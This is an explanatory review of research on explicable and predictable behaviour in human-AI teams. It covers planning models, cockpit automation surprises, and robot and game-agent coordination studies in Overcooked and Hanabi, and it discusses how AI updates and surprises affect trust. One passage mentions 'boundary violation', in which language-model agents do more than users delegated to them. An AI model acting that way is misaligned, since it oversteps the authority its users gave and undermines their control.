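# Explicable behaviour in human-AI teams and the cost of ignoring human expectations

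## How an agent's best plan can look wrong to a teammate

In research on human-AI teams, a robot or software agent's behaviour is explicable when it matches what its human teammates expect. The term comes from automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that works out which actions will take an agent from its current situation to a goal. Planning programs traditionally search for the most efficient course of action, which is enough when the agent works alone. A human teammate, however, also forms expectations about what the agent will do next. Even the agent's best plan may surprise a teammate who has a different understanding of what the agent can do, how much time or effort its actions take, or what it is for.

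### Two models of one agent

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. If the actions have uncertain results, a fixed sequence is not enough, so the agent follows a policy, which is a rule that gives its action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Actions have costs, which may be time, battery charge, money or risk of damage. In the simple case, the cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions.

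The agent's model describes the agent's actions, their effects and costs, and its goal. The planner uses this model, which may contain errors, to compute plans. The human's model of the agent is what a particular person believes about these same things. Nobody writes this second model down, and the person may never have put it into words, but they use it whenever they guess what the agent will do next, and the behaviour they guess is called the expected behaviour.

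A plan π has cost C_A(π) under the agent's model and cost C_H(π) under the human's model of the agent. An agent that plans well selects the plan with the lowest C_A. A person who reasons just as well, and who assumes the agent is efficient, predicts the plan with the lowest C_H. If the two models differ, these can be different plans even though both the agent and the person reasoned correctly. Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues (2017) explain in *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming* that a plan that is optimal for the robot can be suboptimal in the human's model, and therefore inexplicable. To avoid this, the robot needs some estimate of the human's model, which it cannot observe directly. The researchers think acquiring models of the human teammate is perhaps the hardest part of the whole enterprise.

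### A courier with three routes

Suppose a courier robot can carry parcels from a storeroom to an office through a tunnel, a courtyard or a hall. The robot's model contains the true cost of each route, but the person who works with it believes the costs are different.

| Route | True cost (minutes) | Cost the person believes (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | 6 | 12 |
| Courtyard | 7 | 8 |
| Hall | 9 | 6 |

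The robot takes the tunnel, which is its best route. The person expects that route least, because they think the tunnel takes twelve minutes and another route takes six.

Whether a person predicts the robot's choice here depends more on how they rank the routes than on how accurately they estimate the times. Someone who believed that every route takes twice as long as it really does (12, 14 and 18 minutes) would still expect the robot to take the tunnel. Someone who was right about the courtyard and the hall but overestimated the tunnel by two minutes would expect it to take the courtyard, despite having more accurate estimates overall.

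The robot cannot meet the person's expectations about both route and time. The person expects it to take the hall and has allowed six minutes, but the hall takes nine. If it takes the tunnel, the parcel arrives on time by a route the person doesn't expect. Whether the robot's behaviour looks strange therefore depends on which part of it the person can see. A receptionist who only ever meets the robot at the office door might notice nothing unusual when it takes the tunnel.

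The terms "explicable", "predictable" and "legible" are easy to confuse, and researchers have not always used them consistently. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) proposed definitions in *Explicability?*. Explicable behaviour is close to what the observer expects, given a goal the observer knows. Predictable behaviour lets the observer foresee the next steps. Legible behaviour lets the observer tell early which of several goals the agent is pursuing.

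Behaviour can have one of these properties without the other. If the tunnel has no side exits, anyone can foresee the rest of the trip once the courier has entered it, so its behaviour from then on is predictable even though its choice of the tunnel was inexplicable. If the person thought two routes equally quick, either would be explicable, but the person could not predict which one the robot would take. In a similar case from the 2018 paper, a robot on a grid avoids the straight path to its goal because its protruding arm might hit a wall. The detour looks pointless to an observer who has not thought about the arm.

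### What the two models can disagree about

In the arm example, the observer and the agent differ over what the agent can do. The courier example could arise in the same way if the person thinks the robot cannot open the tunnel doors and has to wait for a passer-by. But Chakraborti and colleagues list several other things that an observer may have wrong or see differently: the state of the world, the agent's goals, the reward it is optimising, and how much computation goes into its choices.

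The most common source of trouble is probably a difference in what the agent and its teammate know about the state of the world. *Explicable Policy Search* (Gong and Zhang, 2022) gives the example of a drone flying to a destination in a heavy wind that the observer does not know about. On a calm day the drone would fly nearly straight. In the wind, its most efficient path is a wide curve, which looks wrong to the observer. A zigzag with more sharp turns is less efficient, but it stays closer to the straight line the observer expects.

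People can also be wrong about the world when they give instructions. *BASIS* (2026), a benchmark for agents built on large language models, contains cases in which a user's instruction rests on an incomplete, outdated or incorrect belief, so following it faithfully may not achieve what the user wants. When the instructions were flawed, the agents recognised the discrepancy and adapted to it in only 19.1% of cases. An agent that does adapt will do something other than what the user asked for, and may well look disobedient.

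A person and a robot can agree on every fact and still have different cost functions. If the person counts only minutes, but the robot's designers also made it penalise battery wear or collision risk, the two will rank the same routes differently. Disagreement over the goal is a somewhat different problem, because explicability, as defined above, assumes that the observer knows the goal. If the person thinks the parcel is going to the front desk when it is going to the laboratory, the robot first has to make its destination clear, which is the purpose of legible behaviour.

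Two parties with identical models may still differ because one lacks the computing power to work out the consequences. A planner can compare thousands of action sequences, whereas a person may look only three or four steps ahead. Much of the early work assumed that observers were perfect optimisers, whom Chakraborti and colleagues jokingly call "(super-)humans". Gong and Zhang adopt a common and milder assumption, that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose better options more often than worse ones but don't always choose the best.

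The kind of task affects how likely a mismatch is. When an agent moves through open space, it is reasonable to assume that everyone expects a short path. Tasks with many steps and dependencies have no such default, and according to the same 2018 paper, people's expectations can then differ vastly. An agent may face several different human models within one team.

People form a mental model of an AI system's competence over many interactions, and a software update can suddenly make that model wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) represents the mental model in its simplest form, as a function that marks, for each input, whether the person trusts the AI to get it right, and examines how developers can update the AI without invalidating that function. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) predicts that the problem will grow as systems keep learning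 during use, because it is harder to train people to maintain accurate mental models of a machine that keeps changing.

The robot is right in the courier example, but the definitions don't guarantee this. If the tunnel had flooded and the robot's map did not show it, the person's low opinion of the tunnel would be more accurate, and their surprise would be a useful warning.

### Surprise in the cockpit

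Airline pilots faced this problem decades before researchers formalized it. In the 1980s, airliners gained flight management systems, computers that could steer the aircraft along a stored route and change its speed and altitude without a new command from the crew. Wiener (1989) found that pilots were enthusiastic about flying the new aircraft but had mixed feelings about how automation affected workload and errors. Roughly 55% of the Boeing 757 pilots in his study with more than a year on the type agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them.

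Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, asked Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline to describe times when the flight computer had surprised them. One crew had been told by air traffic control to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and had not changed the cruise altitude stored in the computer. When the aircraft reached the displayed point for starting its descent, it stayed level. By the time the pilots had worked out why and started the descent themselves, the airspeed had dropped from 280 to 190 knots. The computer then put the aircraft into a descent of 6,000 feet a minute to regain its path, which caused an air traffic control alert. The software had followed its rules throughout, but it was using a cruise altitude of 31,000 feet while the pilots were working from 29,000.

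Other pilots in the survey sent in 28 reports that the system had changed mode without a command, and 25 that they could not anticipate or understand what it did to hold its vertical path. The airline sent the questionnaire to 887 pilots and 135 replied, so the reports are better evidence of what kinds of surprise occur than of how often they occur.

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, drew a general sequence from this research. A wrong entry, or a mode change that the system makes by itself, can create a mismatch between what the crew thinks the automation is set up to do and its actual setup. The crew generally notices the mismatch from the aircraft's odd behaviour rather than from the displays, for example when it flies through an altitude at which it should have levelled off. By then there may be little time left to recover. Woods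 and Sarter argue that these automation surprises are most likely when the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the user's mental model has gaps, and the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

This became more or less the accepted view in the industry. *Understanding Autoflight* quotes a 1996 report in which a human factors team at the US Federal Aviation Administration said it had "frequently heard about automation 'surprises'". The report is not fully independent confirmation, because Woods and Sarter had taken part in the agency's work on the subject.

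Woods and Sarter found that these surprises usually had no significant consequences, though they contributed to a small number of near misses and accidents. In *Automation surprise* (2017), De Boer and Hurts surveyed a representative sample of 200 Dutch airline pilots and found that each had about three surprises a year on average, rarely with serious consequences. Fewer than 10% of the cases they reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state. Woods and Sarter attribute the limited harm largely to expert crews, who learn to work around the machine. If they are right, the same surprises would do more harm when people have less training, although the surveys cannot test this.

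From cockpits the concern spread to automated teammates in general. Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, began from what people need in order to work together at all. The participants have to agree to cooperate, be mutually predictable, be able to redirect one another, and maintain common ground, by which they mean the knowledge and assumptions that the parties share. Their third challenge applies the demand for predictability to machines: an agent should be reasonably predictable to its human teammates and reasonably able to predict them. (They use the word broadly, to cover much of what planning researchers would later call explicable.)

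Klein and his co-authors described a tension between adaptability and predictability that persists today. People readily hand a task to a simple mechanism whose workings they can see, but hesitate to hand it to a complex one. Making an agent more adaptable, even to its operator's own working style, can make it harder to predict, and the operator may then be reluctant to adapt in return. Klein and his co-authors don't call for complete predictability, since signalling and monitoring take time and energy that good partners try to save. A driver rushing someone to hospital may have good reason to break the usual traffic rules, and can switch on the emergency blinkers to warn others not to rely on the driver to follow them. They base their argument on experience and earlier research, not on an experiment of their own.

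Users of language-model agents have since made the same complaint. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) studied people using commercial agents for the first time, and the first barrier it identified was agent behaviour that did not fit users' mental models. Some participants hesitated to send a prompt because they could not tell how much the agent would do. Others wrote long, detailed prompts to keep it on track. Participants were still charitable towards the agents, even when tasks failed, perhaps partly because the agents were new to them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) puts the more serious version of the problem in a separate category, boundary violation, in which an agent reaches further or does more than the user understood they had delegated.

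### From a wrong prediction to a worse team

Ignoring a person's expectations can harm the team through a chain of events, as might happen in the courier example. The person expects the robot to come through the hall, so they walk to the far end with a second parcel for it to pick up. The robot surprises them by coming out of the tunnel instead, and they lose some minutes walking back. On the next run they watch the robot when they could be doing something else, or they order it into the hall. After a few such episodes they trust it less and stop giving it urgent parcels.

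A person who expected the robot to take the hall will, almost by definition, be surprised to see it emerge from the tunnel. It is also hard to doubt that people act on predictions of their teammates when the work is tightly coupled because, as Klein and colleagues observe, they can only plan their own part by anticipating what the others will do. But this depends on the task, since someone who is only watching the robot has made no plan that its route could disrupt.

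*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) cites a study in which players who estimated an AI agent's abilities more accurately won more often. This is some evidence that a better model of the agent improves joint work, but players who are good at judging an agent may also be good at the game for other reasons.

The later links most need evidence, and it should be quantitative. The tunnel saves the robot three minutes over the hall on every run. If the robot's appearance there delays the person by two minutes, the team is still ahead, at least if a minute of the robot's time is worth a minute of the person's (which one may doubt). If the delay is five minutes, the team is behind. The result also depends heavily on how long the wrong belief lasts. A person who learns after one surprise that the tunnel is quick is delayed only once, while the robot saves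 half an hour over ten runs, but a person who never learns is delayed every time. Gong and Zhang assume that the observer's inaccurate beliefs do not easily change, which they consider reasonable for ingrained cognitive biases but less so when the person merely lacks a piece of information.

An unexpected route might make the person trust the robot less, or the parcel's arrival on time might persuade them that the robot knows the building better than they do. Even if they trust it less, they might use it just as much. Only experiments in which people's own work depends on the agent can settle these questions.

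Researchers writing about explicable behaviour often treat it as settled that ignoring human expectations harms a team. Gong and Zhang open by stating that it can lead to loss of trust and worse team performance. They cite a text on explainable AI from the US defence research agency DARPA and the 2017 paper on cognitive teaming, which Zhang co-wrote. In that paper, Chakraborti and colleagues warn that a badly designed robot teammate could cause misaligned coordination, poorly calibrated trust, slower decisions and even safety risks, but theirs is a position paper and they measured none of these effects.

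Gong and Zhang's own study could not have measured them either. Their method trains an agent to weigh task reward against how expected its behaviour looks. They treat the human as a "sole observer" and leave collaboration to future work. Participants rated demonstrations of a simulated car on a scale from 1 to 10, and had no task of their own that a surprising manoeuvre could disrupt.

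## How unexpected behaviour disrupts shared work

To measure the harm from surprise, researchers have to give the person a job that depends on the agent. Even then, a team can lose time for two different reasons, and researchers cannot tell which from the score alone. In the courier example, the person may wait at the far end of the hall while the robot comes out of the tunnel. This lost time is harm from surprise, because the person predicted the robot wrongly, and more explicable behaviour would help. Or the robot may wait in the storeroom for a parcel that the person has already decided to carry over on foot. Here the robot has predicted the person wrongly and needs a better model of them. The team would lose this time even if the person knew exactly what the robot was going to do.

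### Reaching for a cup

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) had eighteen people fill tea orders with a two-armed robot. For each order, the robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which cup it was and fetch the matching ingredients from colour-coded bins. The robot did not respond to the participant, so only the participant's predictions could go wrong.

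The robot moved in one of three ways. Functional motion reached the cup without hitting anything but could twist and turn on the way, because the planner found the path by random sampling. Predictable motion took the direct, efficient path that people expect when they know which cup the robot is after. Chakraborti and colleagues would call this motion explicable. Legible motion swung out to one side so that an observer could tell early which cup the robot was heading for. Each participant worked with all three, and the researchers balanced the order across the group. All the motions took the same amount of time, so any delay came from the shape of the reach.

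The main measure was coordination time, the time from the robot's first movement until the participant named the right cup or began reaching for the right ingredients. The researchers measured it on the third order, when the two remaining cups stood close together and far from the robot. Coordination took longest with functional motion and less time with predictable motion. Legible motion cut the time by a further 33%, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster with it than with predictable motion. The team also took significantly longer to finish the whole order with functional motion than with predictable motion, but total time did not differ significantly between predictable and legible motion. Some participants who had guessed the cup early looked back at the robot to check, and lost some of the time they had gained.

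The participant could not start their half of the job until the robot's goal was clear. One woman called out "Wait for me!" as she hurried to catch up. Some people hesitated during the functional motion even on orders where they already knew which cup was next. This suggests that odd movement can distract people even when they don't need to infer the robot's goal, although the researchers only observed the hesitation and did not time it. One man noticed that the cups came in the same order each time, and he coordinated almost at once with the functional motion because he no longer needed to infer the goal from the movement.

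The result for functional motion comes from a bad case. The planner gives a different path each time it runs, so the researchers generated a small set and used the least legible one to study what happens when such motion accidentally misleads people. An average path would presumably have caused less disruption.

Of the other two motions, people coordinated faster with the legible one than the predictable one, except when the cups stood far apart and both worked equally well. Yet the legible motion was the less expected of the two. In a follow-up study, 16 people thought about how the robot would reach for the cup and then watched videos of both motions. They chose the predictable motion as the better match about 70% of the time. The practice round of the main experiment had also used predictable motion, which would have strengthened that expectation. A small departure from expected behaviour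 can evidently help the team if it gives the person information they need for their own part of the work.

Participants in the joint task tended to rate the legible motion as slightly more predictable than the motion designed to be predictable, whose direct path some described as inefficient. Dragan and colleagues think people rationalised, so that whichever motion was easy to work with seemed in hindsight like the one they would have expected. If so, a questionnaire given after shared work partly measures how well the work went, and researchers studying expectations need to ask about them beforehand.

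### Waiting at the wrong pot

The reverse problem became prominent when researchers began to train cooperative agents by self-play, in which an agent learns by trial and error with a copy of itself as its partner. Self-play had produced champions at Go and other competitive games, but Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) argued in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* that it would work poorly for cooperation.

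Two small games illustrate the risk of assuming that a partner will play perfectly. In the competitive game, an agent that plans for a perfect opponent takes the branch that guarantees it 3 points. The opponent's mistakes can only help this agent, which gets 7 points if the opponent blunders. In the cooperative game, an agent that plans for a perfect partner takes the branch where the two of them could get 8 points together. If the partner makes a mistake, both get 1, the worst outcome in the game. A partner's mistakes hurt, particularly if the agent made no allowance for them.

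To test this, the researchers built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then put it in a dish and serve it for 20 points. Some of the five kitchens are so cramped that the cooks easily collide, and in others they have to divide the labour. The researchers compared three kinds of agent: one trained by self-play, one trained within a population of other agents, and one trained with a model that imitated human players. The imitation model was crude because they had only about 16 recorded games between people for each kitchen.

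The first two kinds of agent played excellently with copies of themselves, but with a simulated human partner they struggled to match an agent that only imitated people. The researchers then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one kind of agent in all five kitchens. Teams with the agent trained on the human model scored significantly higher than teams with either of the others. That agent was ahead in three kitchens and roughly level with the best alternative in the other two. In some cases its teams outscored pairs of people.

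The teams appear to have lost points because the agents misjudged what their human partners would do. In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top pot, while people used both. An agent would wait for its partner to deliver soup from the top pot while the partner was busy filling the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents expected traffic to flow clockwise for some parts of the job and anticlockwise for others. People had no such preference, so the two kept colliding until the human gave way. Carroll and colleagues call these observations speculative, but they are consistent with a separate measurement, in which the self-play agents' assumptions about their partners predicted real people's actions poorly, while the imitation model predicted them reasonably well.

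Most of this harm seems to come from the agent's failure to predict the human. The player at the bottom pot may well have been puzzled by a partner standing idle across the room, but the team lost points because the partner was idle, and the player's puzzlement added little to the loss. The experiment cannot show exactly how much of the loss each caused, because nobody asked the players what they expected the agent to do.

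In the most cramped kitchen, however, players learned to keep out of the way of the self-play agents, which always carried soup out by the same path, even when someone was standing in it. Carroll and colleagues guess that this is why the gap between the agents was narrower with real people than with the simulated partner, which could not adapt. A person with a good model of the agent can thus make up for some of the effects of the agent's poor model of the person. This is easier when the agent is rigid, because its behaviour is quicker to learn.

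The imitation model may have helped only because it was erratic and so exposed the agent to a wider range of situations, whether or not it resembled a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely because training in a population should also have made agents more robust but did not solve the problem, though they did not rule it out. They also found that a wrong model of the human can be worse than none. A planning agent that relied on the imitation model got stuck in loops when its simulated partner behaved differently from the model.

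An agent that correctly predicts a human's skill can still disrupt the work if it misjudges what the human wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a version of the game in which tomato soup takes many extra moves, making it a poor choice under the game's scoring. A player who dislikes onions might make it anyway. An agent trained only with partners who cooked onion soup spoiled the tomato soup because it had not learned that anyone might want one.

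### Conventions that only one player knows

Misunderstandings in the card game Hanabi are harder to see than collisions in a kitchen, because they arise from hints that both players have to interpret the same way. Two players try to build five coloured piles, each running from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Players see their partner's cards but not their own. A hint can only point out all the partner's cards of one colour or one number, and hints are scarce. Good players therefore use shared conventions to give hints more than their literal meaning.

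Agents that learn together can settle on conventions no person would guess. Carroll and colleagues mention Hanabi agents that used the hints "red" and "yellow" to signal that the partner's newest card was playable, whatever its colour. A person who does not know this code misreads the agent's hint, and the agent expects an action that the person has no reason to take.

Unexpected behaviour can disrupt shared work even when all the partners are AI agents. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), learning agents could play well with partners from their own training run but scored only slightly above zero with partners from separate runs. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues survey published scores and show that some learned agents have the same weakness, and how it carries over to human partners.

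| Agent | Average score with a copy of itself | With unfamiliar agents | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD (learned) | 24.0 | 3.0 | not reported |
| SAD+AUX (learned) | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play (learned) | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |
| Intentional AI (hand-written rules) | 12.6 | 13.8 | 15.0 |

The scores come from experiments run under different conditions, so small differences mean little. But the second and third agents did well with unfamiliar agents and scored much lower with people. Intentional AI, whose rules include an explicit model of how the human player thinks, scored low with itself and slightly higher with people. For comparison, *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports an average of 17 for pairs of people on one Hanabi website. Online averages are a rough guide because people often abandon a game once a perfect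 score is out of reach, as *The Hanabi Challenge* notes.

In their own experiment, Siu and colleagues had 29 people play three games with Other-Play and three with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules. The players did not know which partner was which. Other-Play's training method was designed to avoid private conventions, and the researchers expected it to score higher and be the more popular partner.

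The scores did not differ significantly (p = .709, meaning chance alone would often produce a gap that large). But when people compared the two partners, they favoured SmartBot on seven of eight questions, including which one they had understood better and which they preferred to play with. The exception was mental workload, and some players reported a low workload with Other-Play only because they had given up trying to cooperate with it. "I gave him information and he just throws it away," one complained. Experienced players rated Other-Play much lower than SmartBot, while novices rated the two about the same.

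The mismatch between preference and score was clearest among the best teams. Three players reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, and all three gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot. A team's score should therefore not be inferred from how much people liked the agent, or the reverse.

The study also does not rule out that the unreadable conventions hurt performance. With 29 players and a freshly shuffled deck each time, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Other-Play also scores slightly higher than SmartBot when each plays with a partner that shares its conventions (24.1 points against 23.0), so misunderstandings may have lowered its score more. Isolating the effect of the conventions would require pairing the same agent with people who had learned them and people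 who had not, but this study compared two agents that differed in many ways.

Siu and colleagues suggest that an unpredictable partner prevents experts from using what they know, but their data give this idea little support. They note that experience correlated with higher scores when people played with SmartBot (.25), and that the correlation with Other-Play was not significant. But the Other-Play correlation was .19, which is hardly different. Players' scores rose from the first set of three games to the second, which suggests that people were adapting to the game or to their partners.

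### An update that moves the errors

Many people work with AI systems that only give advice. The system recommends a diagnosis or a loan decision, and the person accepts or overrides it. The person needs to predict where the system will go wrong. The system makes no predictions about the person, so again only the person's expectations can be mistaken.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how people form this picture. They hired 25 online workers for each version of a game in which objects pass along an assembly line and an AI called Marvin says whether each one is defective. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 for accepting wrong advice. They could instead press a button to compute the answer independently, which neither earned nor lost money. Accepting advice therefore made money on average only if Marvin was more than 80% likely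 to be right. Workers could not learn to judge the objects themselves, so they could earn money only by learning when to trust Marvin.

On average, the workers learned, and their earnings moved closer to the best possible as the game went on, but they learned through mistakes that lost them money. In one worker's game, Marvin was wrong about all small circles. She lost money on a small red circle and began to override Marvin on small red circles, then lost more on small blue ones. She made most of her mistakes in about the first 45 rounds and only later understood that colour didn't matter. Teams earned more when a single combination of two features, such as red and square, described Marvin's errors than when it took two combinations. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features. Bansal and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to filter out people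 who weren't trying, so the averages may make the learning look easier than it was.

The companion paper *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) found that a software update can make the AI more accurate but the team perform worse, because the new version makes errors where users have learned to trust it.

The assembly-line payoffs show how this is possible. Suppose that in every 100 objects, Marvin is right about 80 and wrong about the other 20, which are all small circles. A worker who has learned this accepts the advice on the 80, overrides it on the 20, and earns $3.20. The developers then release a version that is right about 90 objects in 100. It is right about all the small circles but wrong about ten large squares that the old version got right. The worker still overrides the advice on small circles, which they could now safely accept, and accepts the other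 80 recommendations. Of those, 70 are right and earn $2.80, and ten are wrong and cost $1.60. The worker now makes $1.20 per hundred objects, less than half the earlier amount, even though the assistant is more accurate.

If the ten remaining errors had all been small circles, the worker would have kept earning $3.20 and could have reached $3.60 after noticing which circles were now safe. Bansal and colleagues call this kind of update compatible with the user's earlier experience. In tests on three high-stakes classification tasks, they found that standard training methods do not produce compatible updates. They proposed a training objective that penalises new errors, which lets developers trade some accuracy for compatibility.

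According to *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025), team performance drops after an update and eventually returns to its earlier level as users correct their picture of the system. How long this takes must depend heavily on feedback. Workers on the assembly line learned the result after every object, but a doctor who accepts a wrong prediction about a patient may not find out for weeks, if at all. If updates are frequent, users may never catch up. The same paper warns that some users will defer to the new version simply because they assume it is better. They would then be least careful right after an update, when they most need to check the system's predictions.

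*Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026) states that little earlier work has compared how different patterns of AI errors affect the people who have to detect them.

### Learned partners since 2025

Most of the results so far date from 2015 to 2023 and use agents that are old by the field's standards. Newer experiments with learned partners partly support these results.

The 2021 Hanabi experiment tested only one learned agent, on 29 mostly experienced players, so it could not show whether people dislike learned partners in general. Siu, Peña and colleagues ran a Hanabi experiment with 241 people, reported in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), and again found a gap between people's preferences and the team's score. The final score predicted preferences less well than several properties of the agent that the researchers could measure without human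 players, such as how varied its actions were and how well it played with other AI agents.

Later questionnaires measure cooperation separately from the score. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) developed scales for rating how cooperative a partner seems, based partly on Hanabi games in which 94 people each played with another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent.

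In Overcooked, researchers have mainly tried to train agents that can work with more kinds of partner. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) was an early success. Its agent trained with several different conventions, and in the ring-shaped kitchen people scored higher with it than with an expert human partner. The convention learned through ordinary self-play was the best fit in only about half of the situations where the conventions called for different moves. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varied both the kitchens and the partners during training. Seventy-three people played with each of six agents, and the paper reports that its agent coordinated with people better than the alternatives. Carroll and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that training across many more kitchens might improve coordination by pushing agents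 towards more general habits that people share.

These studies essentially compare training methods. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) has the same design, with 40 people, six agents and a harder kitchen in which partners can prepare two different dishes. Such comparisons can show which agent is the better partner, but not whether it did better because it predicted people more accurately or because people could predict it more easily.

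The most direct test of whether a person's mental model of an agent matters is to change that model and leave the agent alone. Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) did this in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, with 60 people in a fast surveillance and reconnaissance task. Some read documentation about their AI teammate beforehand, some trained alongside it, and some got no introduction. Both prepared groups developed sophisticated team strategies sooner than the unprepared group, and the readers did so fastest. The most useful information was how the agent made its decisions and where it was stronger or weaker than a person. These results are good evidence that a poor model of the agent slows a team down, but the documentation also made its readers too cautious to reach high scores.

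People who get no introduction to an AI partner sometimes test it themselves to learn how it behaves. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), participants working with an AI partner could choose their role on each move. When the right answer seemed obvious, some chose their role to see what the AI would do, and used what they learned later. Testing a partner on an easy move risks little in a game. In the courier's building, the equivalent would be to send the robot off with an unimportant parcel and see which way it goes.

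Robotics researchers have also returned to legible motion. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), 15 people used a game controller to steer a robot arm towards one of two boxes only eight centimetres apart, while the robot assisted in either a standard or a legible way. The researchers chose not to stop the arm halfway to ask people what they thought it was aiming for, because the interruption would have disturbed the task and raised safety risks. That was sensible, but it means the physical trials did not measure when people understood the robot's aim, as the tea experiment so informatively did.

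It is unclear how far these results apply to other kinds of team. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) reviewed 53 experimental papers and identified five types of human-AI team, which differ in how much members depend on each other and how they divide roles. They doubt that findings transfer safely from one type to another. For instance, a cook who collides with an agent loses points immediately, while a loan officer with an outdated understanding of the system may lose nothing until an unusual application comes in.

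It is also unclear how much unexpected behaviour by language-model agents disrupts shared work. First-time users have complained that these agents don't behave as they expected, but complaints don't measure lost work, and the Overcooked and Hanabi experiments used a different kind of system. A language model learns from human writing, so its habits may be closer to human conventions than those of an agent that has only played with copies of itself. A person can also ask it what it is about to do, which was impossible with the Hanabi agents. But an agent that works alone for an hour can go much further in an unexpected direction before anyone notices than one that takes turns with its partner.

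## How unexpected behaviour changes trust and reliance

When a robot does something unexpected, the lost time affects only that run, but the person's opinion of the robot lasts longer and can determine whether they send it at all next time.

Researchers usually describe this longer effect as a loss of trust, where trust is a person's willingness to depend on the agent when they would lose something if it failed. According to the review *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), the classic definition comes from Mayer and colleagues, who in 1995 defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. They thought trust rests on judgements of the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Lee and See later adapted the idea to automation.

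Reliance is what the person does with the agent. They may delegate a job to it, follow its advice, watch it work, override it or stop using it. Questionnaires measure trust, and reliance shows up in behaviour. Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, connect the two with a short calculation. Let p be the chance, in the person's opinion, that the agent will do the job well enough; trust rises with p. Success is worth U₊ to the person, failure is worth U₋ (a negative number), and turning the agent down costs c. The person relies on the agent if

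p · U₊ + (1 − p) · U₋ > −c

Suppose a courier robot's colleague gains 10 points when the robot delivers a parcel, loses 30 when the parcel goes missing, and loses 2 overall when they carry it on foot instead. The colleague should send the robot if they think it is more than 70% likely to succeed. For an urgent parcel, whose loss would take away 90 points, they need to be more than 88% sure. Someone who puts the robot's chances at 80% will therefore give it the ordinary parcels and carry the urgent ones. If a surprise lowers their estimate to 75%, they will keep doing this, but if it falls to 65%, they will carry every parcel themselves. People may therefore report less trust in an agent on a questionnaire and still use it as much as before. They may also use it less because more is at stake, even if they trust it as much as they did.

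### Surprise with and without failure

An AI courier can surprise its human colleague and still succeed, for example by taking a tunnel instead of the expected hall and arriving on time. It can also fail without surprising anyone, by taking the hall and arriving late as it always does. If an agent does something odd and then fails, nobody can tell whether the odd behaviour or the failure lowered people's trust.

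In *Explanations and trust*, Lyons, Hamdan and Vo (2023) showed 148 people online videos of an urban search-and-rescue scenario. A robot teammate followed its planned search path in the first search and departed from it in a later one. The robot and its human partner held a debriefing after each search, and the researchers compared four kinds of explanation for the departure. Trust fell after the unexpected behaviour, as did ratings of the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity. Participants also shifted responsibility from the human to the robot. The fall was smallest when the explanation attributed the change of path to something the robot had noticed in its surroundings.

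The participants only watched, so the experiment measured trust but not reliance. It also did not test the departure with both good and bad results. *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024) came closer to separating the effect of the departure from the effect of its result. Its 82 participants, mostly university students, each accompanied a four-legged robot through a virtual military mission. The team had to reach a drop zone in time for a helicopter supply drop. Along the way, the participant counted barrels that might be explosives. In training, the robot followed the planned route over a bridge. In the real mission, it turned off early because the river had dried up and it could cross the bed. The participant could not see the river at that point.

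For half the participants, the robot gave spoken updates throughout and, when it turned, said that the river was dry and a faster route was available. For the others, it turned in silence. The researchers also varied the outcome. Some teams arrived two minutes early, while others met quicksand, missed the helicopter and failed the mission.

On a seven-point scale, average trustworthiness fell from 5.1 before the turn to 4.6 just after it. The fall came from the silent robot, because ratings of the robot that explained itself held steady, leaving the two groups 1.2 points apart. By the end, people whose mission had succeeded rated the robot 1.6 points higher than people whose mission had failed. The silent robot regained much of its lost trust if the shortcut worked, and its ratings then did not differ significantly from those of a robot that had explained itself but failed.

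In this experiment, surprise and failure each lowered trust, and failure lowered it at least as much as surprise did. Kox and colleagues had expected a bad result to reduce trust more after a silent turn, but they found no sign of this (p = .445). With only about 20 people in each group, they could have missed a moderate effect. The silent turn barely changed ratings of the robot's benevolence, so people apparently doubted its competence more than its goodwill.

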